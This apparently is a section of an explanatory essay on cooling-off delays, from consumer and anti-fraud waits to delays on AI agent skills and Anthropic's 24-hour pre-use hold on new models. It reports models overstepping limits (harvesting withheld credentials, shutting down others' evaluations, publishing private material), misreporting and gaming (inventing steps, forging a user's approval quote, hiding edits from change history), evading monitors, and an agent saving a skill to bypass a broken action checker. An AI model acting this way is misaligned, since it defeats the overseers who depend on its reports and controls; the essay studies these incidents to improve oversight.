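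The investment rule mainly concerns impulse. Someone who has just read about a friend's profits can reconsider the same offer the next day in a calmer mood. Waits for tokens and apps are more useful against fraud. If a thief obtains a customer's login details and sets up a token on another phone, the customer has until the end of the wait to notice and call the bank. A caller pretending to be from the bank may also persuade someone to install a malicious app. The caller's pressure is strongest while the victim is on the line. A one-day wait forces the call to end and gives the victim time to mention it to a relative, who may have heard of the trick.

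In these cases, nobody has to recognise the fraud when it begins, but something has to reveal it before the wait is over. The bank's warning has to reach the real customer through a channel that the thief does not control. A patient fraudster can also ring again the next day, though this takes more work per victim and gives the victim another chance to become suspicious.

A compulsory wait holds up even people who are sure of what they want, a drawback that a cancellation right mostly avoids. Sovern gives the example of the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 (RESPA), which originally made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. Buyers who wanted to move in were furious. At a Green Bay Packers football game, a crowd surrounded Senator William Proxmire and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress amended the law, and by 2013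 buyers had to have access to the final disclosures only one business day before completion. If an agent's new skill is delayed, a firm's employees may well ask the administrator to turn the delay off.

The UK's rule reduces this burden by applying only to first-time buyers. Experienced investors don't have to wait again, although they can still be hasty or deceived. A firm could treat its agent's extensions similarly. It would delay the first skill that lets the agent pay suppliers and the first that lets it write off debts, but not a small correction to a report format. But a later edit can do more harm than the original skill. Raising a payment limit from £100 to £10,000 gives the agent no new kind of power, so the firm would have to count large increases as new capabilities.

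### Whose haste a delay can cool

An agent seldom saves a skill on an impulse that would pass with time. It doesn't act in anger, and it would not consider its 1% rule for short payments rash the next day. The person who asked for the extension, however, may have done so on impulse.

In an invented case, a wholesaler's office manager has 60 supplier payments to approve on the last day of the month. After the fortieth prompt, she tells the agent to stop asking about anything under £5,000, and the agent saves this as a standing instruction. With no delay, the remaining payments go out that evening and the instruction stays in force for months. If the instruction takes effect only the next morning, she has to finish the other 20 approvals, which is annoying, but by then she may decide that £200 is a better limit.

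A delay can also help a user who has been deceived. For example, a caller posing as an employee of one of a firm's suppliers tells a manager that the supplier's bank account has changed. The manager asks the agent to update the skill that pays that supplier. If the new version has to wait a day, the firm has that day to discover the fraud even if the manager suspects nothing, perhaps because a colleague sees the pending change and rings the supplier on its usual number. If nobody checks, the delay only postpones the payment to the thief by a day.

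How much of the gun evidence applies here depends on what happens when the wait ends. A gun buyer ordinarily has to return to the shop, so a person whose anger has passed can prevent the sale by staying at home. An extension that activates automatically requires no further action, so the manager who has changed her mind has to remember the instruction, find it and cancel it before the deadline. Sovern's buyers also had to act to cancel, and most of them did nothing, but the manager is better off because her instruction has not yet done any harm.

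To get the effect of the second visit, the system would have to ask again when the delay ends and leave the extension off if there is no answer. The question should go to the person who made the request and restate it plainly: "Yesterday you asked the agent to pay invoices under £5,000 without approval. Do you still want this?" 30% of Harrison's customers responded only when the seller contacted them, which suggests that such a question would reach some people whom a silent deadline would not. The system shouldn't ask too often, because if the manager gets 40 of these questions a week, she will soon answer yes to all of them, for the same reason she wanted the instruction.

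Reconsideration probably needs less time than reading by a busy reviewer. If a hasty wish has a half-life of h days, the share of such wishes that survive a wait of t days is

share left = (1/2)^(t/h)

If the impulses behind rash requests have a half-life of one day, half are gone after a day and seven-eighths after three. Extending the wait from three days to seven would remove most of the remaining eighth, but it would delay every sensible request by four more days. With a half-life of a week, even seven days would remove only half. Luca and colleagues' figures on gun purchases can't settle the right length, because they count any compulsory delay as a waiting period, however long it was. For ordinary requests made in irritation at the end of the day, one night seems a reasonable starting point. A firm can check it by counting how many users withdraw their requests, and on which day.

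### Clearance periods for deals between agents

Changing one's mind is harder when another firm's agent is involved. Suppose the wholesaler's agent follows a faulty new skill and orders 500 cases of olive oil instead of 50 from a supplier's agent. The wholesaler can delete the skill, but it can't delete the order from the supplier's system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that an organisation can govern its own agents by itself, but no longer has that control over the whole system once they deal with other organisations' agents.

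A 2026 proposal would give transactions between agents a clearance period before they become final. In the wholesaler's case, this would work only if both firms agreed to the same rule in advance, including what happens if neither responds by the deadline. The supplier would also have to hold 500 cases for a customer who may want only 50, and could lose another sale in the meantime. For a routine order of olive oil, a supplier would probably accept a delay of an hour or two. That is long enough for someone at the wholesaler's to notice an extra zero if the system sends a message, but a manager who is away until Monday would not be back in time.

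## Anthropic's 24-hour hold on new models before internal use

In February 2026, Anthropic kept a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, out of its staff's agent tools for 24 hours while a team tested it, which the company had never done before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety tests, describes the hold. The team found no reason to stop the model, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff had started to use it.

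### Models that help to build their successors

AI companies use new models to work on their own software, often before anyone outside the company can use them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while people supervised and approved the result.

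Models can write a large share of the code without speeding up development by as much. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic estimated in August that its models were speeding up its AI development but had not doubled the pace, and it was less sure of this than before. Still, a fault in one model can affect the next. For example, if a model sometimes reports that a test has passed without running it, and engineers rely on that model to check the software that trains its successor, they may miss errors in that software.

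People decide to train a new model and put it to work, so it is not a self-extension in the way that "match-payments" is. New models also arrive far less often than skills, so a company can assign a whole team to examine each one. A reviewer at the wholesaler's can find the 1% rule by reading the third step of a text file, but a model's habits are spread over a vast set of numbers, so the team has to give it tasks and watch what it does.

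A check before public release would come too late for this purpose, and it would miss models that are never released. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release.

### What the team did in 24 hours

Anthropic previously let staff use a version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The model could then work in tools such as Claude Code, sometimes in auto mode, where a program decides whether to allow the agent's actions. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic wanted more assurance. It was concerned that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour conflicts with its developers' intentions, could act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems.

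During the hold, Anthropic blocked the model from these agent tools and gave access only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick sets of tests in parallel.

In one set of tests, an automated auditor placed the model in simulated situations and looked for misconduct. The team repeated this audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of suspecting a test, since a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Other tests measured how well it could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how well it could reason without writing its steps down. The team ran the model on a week of real requests from Anthropic's internal use of coding agents and reviewed its recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get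 it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The team turned the results into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The hold therefore combined a delay with an approval requirement. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

### What the tests found

The team found no evidence that the model had consistent goals of its own that conflicted with what its developers wanted, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

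Other results were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes invented steps or data, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs of difficult mathematical problems. Its skill made this behavior harder to spot in the records of its work, though Anthropic considered it still detectable. The model was also much better at reasoning without writing anything down, so it could more plausibly plan something without leaving a trace.

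The team saw real faults, and the model went into use anyway. That may have been reasonable, because the hold led to a yes-or-no decision about the most acute dangers. Invented steps are a reason to check a model's work closely, but they hardly justify keeping everyone from using it.

### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. By then, Anthropic had recorded a few dozen significant incidents during that use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end an evaluation that was no longer producing useful results, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model prepared technical material for a staff member and posted it on a public web page, although the staff member had not wanted it made public.

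In several cases, the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained login credentials that Anthropic had withheld. Once, after finding a way to edit files without permission, it took steps to keep the edits out of the change history.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. If that's right, the team's main conclusion during the hold was correct, but it missed how reckless the model could be. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It later changed the training to reduce such behaviour and found the final version much improved.

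Anthropic's automated monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (a completion is one output of the model). It found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, or records of the agent's work. By the formula used for staged rollouts, a random sample would need about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. Anthropic's whole assessment of the model generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and the hold was a small part of that assessment.

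Targeted tests can improve on these odds by creating situations in which misconduct is tempting. Such situations arise in ordinary use without anyone thinking of them. In one case, a bug stopped most of the model's commands from working, and the model used a permitted command to run code indirectly.

### Whether a longer hold would have helped

Anthropic gives several reasons why the tests missed the worst behaviour, and only some of them concern the length of the hold.

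The model misbehaved most seriously in long sessions on networked computers. The automated auditor has trouble simulating very long sessions convincingly, so another week with it would mostly have produced more short ones. The extra transcripts would have helped find rare behaviour, but running more tests in parallel would do the same.

Varied use is harder to get. Anthropic restricted access to a small group to limit the possible damage, so the model was used for fewer kinds of work during the hold than it was later. Adding people would have made the test more realistic but weakened the hold. The monitored internal use that followed served much the same purpose as a staged rollout.

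The short window also encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures, and more time would clearly have helped here. The testers seem to have treated the minimum wait as a deadline for their own work, which made it sensible to look for the worst and most obvious problems first.

Anthropic could have avoided some of that time pressure. It concluded afterwards that it should rehearse the tests on an even earlier version of the model, to find out which ones don't work. If a test breaks during a 24-hour hold and takes three hours to repair, the team loses an eighth of the time available for that test. A rehearsal the week before saves those hours without lengthening the hold. Anthropic is also building more tests that run inside the agent tools its staff use, which should improve the testing of long sessions more than extra days with the old tests would.

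### How much a pass is worth

The best argument for the hold is that some failures can't be undone. If a model copies its weights to a computer outside the company, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, so a one-day delay is justified even for a rough check. The tests also gave Anthropic early warning of habits to watch for, such as inventing steps. The company thinks the hold was worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models.

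But passing a rough check should change people's minds only a little about subtle faults. In an invented example, 10% of new models have a dangerous fault, and the tests never stop a sound model. If the fault is blatant and the tests catch it 90% of the time, the chance that a model has it falls from 10% to 1.1% once the model passes:

0.10 × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1%

If the fault appears only in long sessions and the tests catch it 20% of the time, passing lowers the chance that the model has the fault only to 8.2%. The model passes the same hold in both cases, so someone who hears only that it passed can't tell which faults the tests were likely to catch. Anthropic calls the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check", but also refers to "a successful alignment review" in the same document.

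Green's objection, that human oversight can make people comfortable with a risky system, applies only weakly here, because without the hold staff would have received the same model a day earlier. It would apply more strongly if Anthropic began giving new models wider permissions because they had passed the hold.

Another limitation is that Anthropic trained the model, chose the tests, made the decision and wrote the only detailed account of it. Anthropic is frank about what its team missed, but the hold it describes ended in approval, so the account contains no example of a finding serious enough to stop or postpone a model.

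### Later models and a skill for getting round a safeguard

Two later system cards list no section on the hold in their tables of contents. They are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. This doesn't mean that Anthropic dropped the hold, which was new in February and may since have become too routine to need its own section.

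In September, Anthropic said its automated audit still had relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Outside testers, rather than the company's internal tests, had caught some recent incidents. In internal use, Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.1 probably did so less often than Mythos 5.

In one incident, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 extended itself after the program that checks the agent's actions in auto mode stopped working. The agent wrote a script that would run any command added to a certain text file, and saved this workaround as a new skill to get around future outages. A hold on the model could not have caught the skill, because the skill did not exist yet. A one-day delay on new skills would have kept the workaround out of use for that day and given someone a chance to delete it.

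Fable 5.1 also got past an approval gate. A deletion tool required the user's explicit approval, and the agent supplied an approval quote that the user had never written. An approval gate for skills would fail in the same way if the agent could report the approval itself.

### Pauses with work assigned to them

Anthropic also used pauses longer than 24 hours in 2026. The company trains models partly on environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic reward for success, and some of them accidentally reward cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. Starting in April, the company froze all changes to the environments in use, and the freeze lasted roughly a month.

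Unlike a fixed wait for each new environment, the freeze stopped the queue from growing and gave people specific work. Anthropic asked the owners of environments to test and repair them while other teams rebuilt the review process. The company flagged over 10% of its environments for problems such as cheating or broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

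Anthropic has also undone part of a model's training. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. Because that copy predated these habits, resuming from it was cleaner than deleting a faulty skill. Anthropic also changed the training environments so that the model would not learn the habits again.

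OpenAI also uses pauses and reviews. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in August. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

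A safety case could avoid one weakness of a short hold. When testers run out of time before finding a problem, their result looks much like that of a thorough search that found none. An unfinished safety case has visible gaps, and a strict reviewer can refuse permission until someone fills them, though this depends on the reviewer's independence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the decision. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026.

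### From warning to repair

After a hold ends, safety depends partly on how quickly people respond to problems that monitoring reveals. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report this as "time-to-review-and-patch", the sum of three periods:

time to review and patch = time from action to warning + time from warning to review + time from review to repair

They illustrate it with an incident in which an OpenAI agent reached an external chatbot through the internet's address system. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so almost 90% of the total of about two hours and 48 minutes came after the review began. The attack on axios was also detected quickly but took much longer to stop.

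People at Anthropic almost always review the transcripts selected for them within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. A new model can therefore work for longer than its 24-hour hold before a person reads the first warning about it. Automatic blocks act sooner, and they stopped several of Fable 5.1's attempts to get around restrictions, but they usually stop only one action, and the agent can then try another.

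Monitors also produce far more warnings than people can read. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and after further automatic filtering, people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags needing human review. At 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether they could work fast enough. A government could therefore treat a sudden rise in time-to-review-and-patch as a possible sign that a company's reviewers were overwhelmed.

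The measure leaves out problems that no monitor flags, because timing starts only when a monitor flags one. A company could also improve its figure by flagging only the easiest cases. Pistillo and colleagues therefore pair it with a second measure, the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. Companies have let outsiders test their monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

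A company could test a hold by putting a deliberately misaligned model through it and checking whether the team stops it. The result would depend heavily on the choice of tests. Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty environments and gave it simulated tasks based partly on real hacking incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated confinement and attack other systems, and none of the company's ordinary models misbehaved as badly. But Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish a deliberately misaligned model, "Hacker-Opus", from ordinary ones. A team using only those tests could have approved such a model even after a month-long hold.
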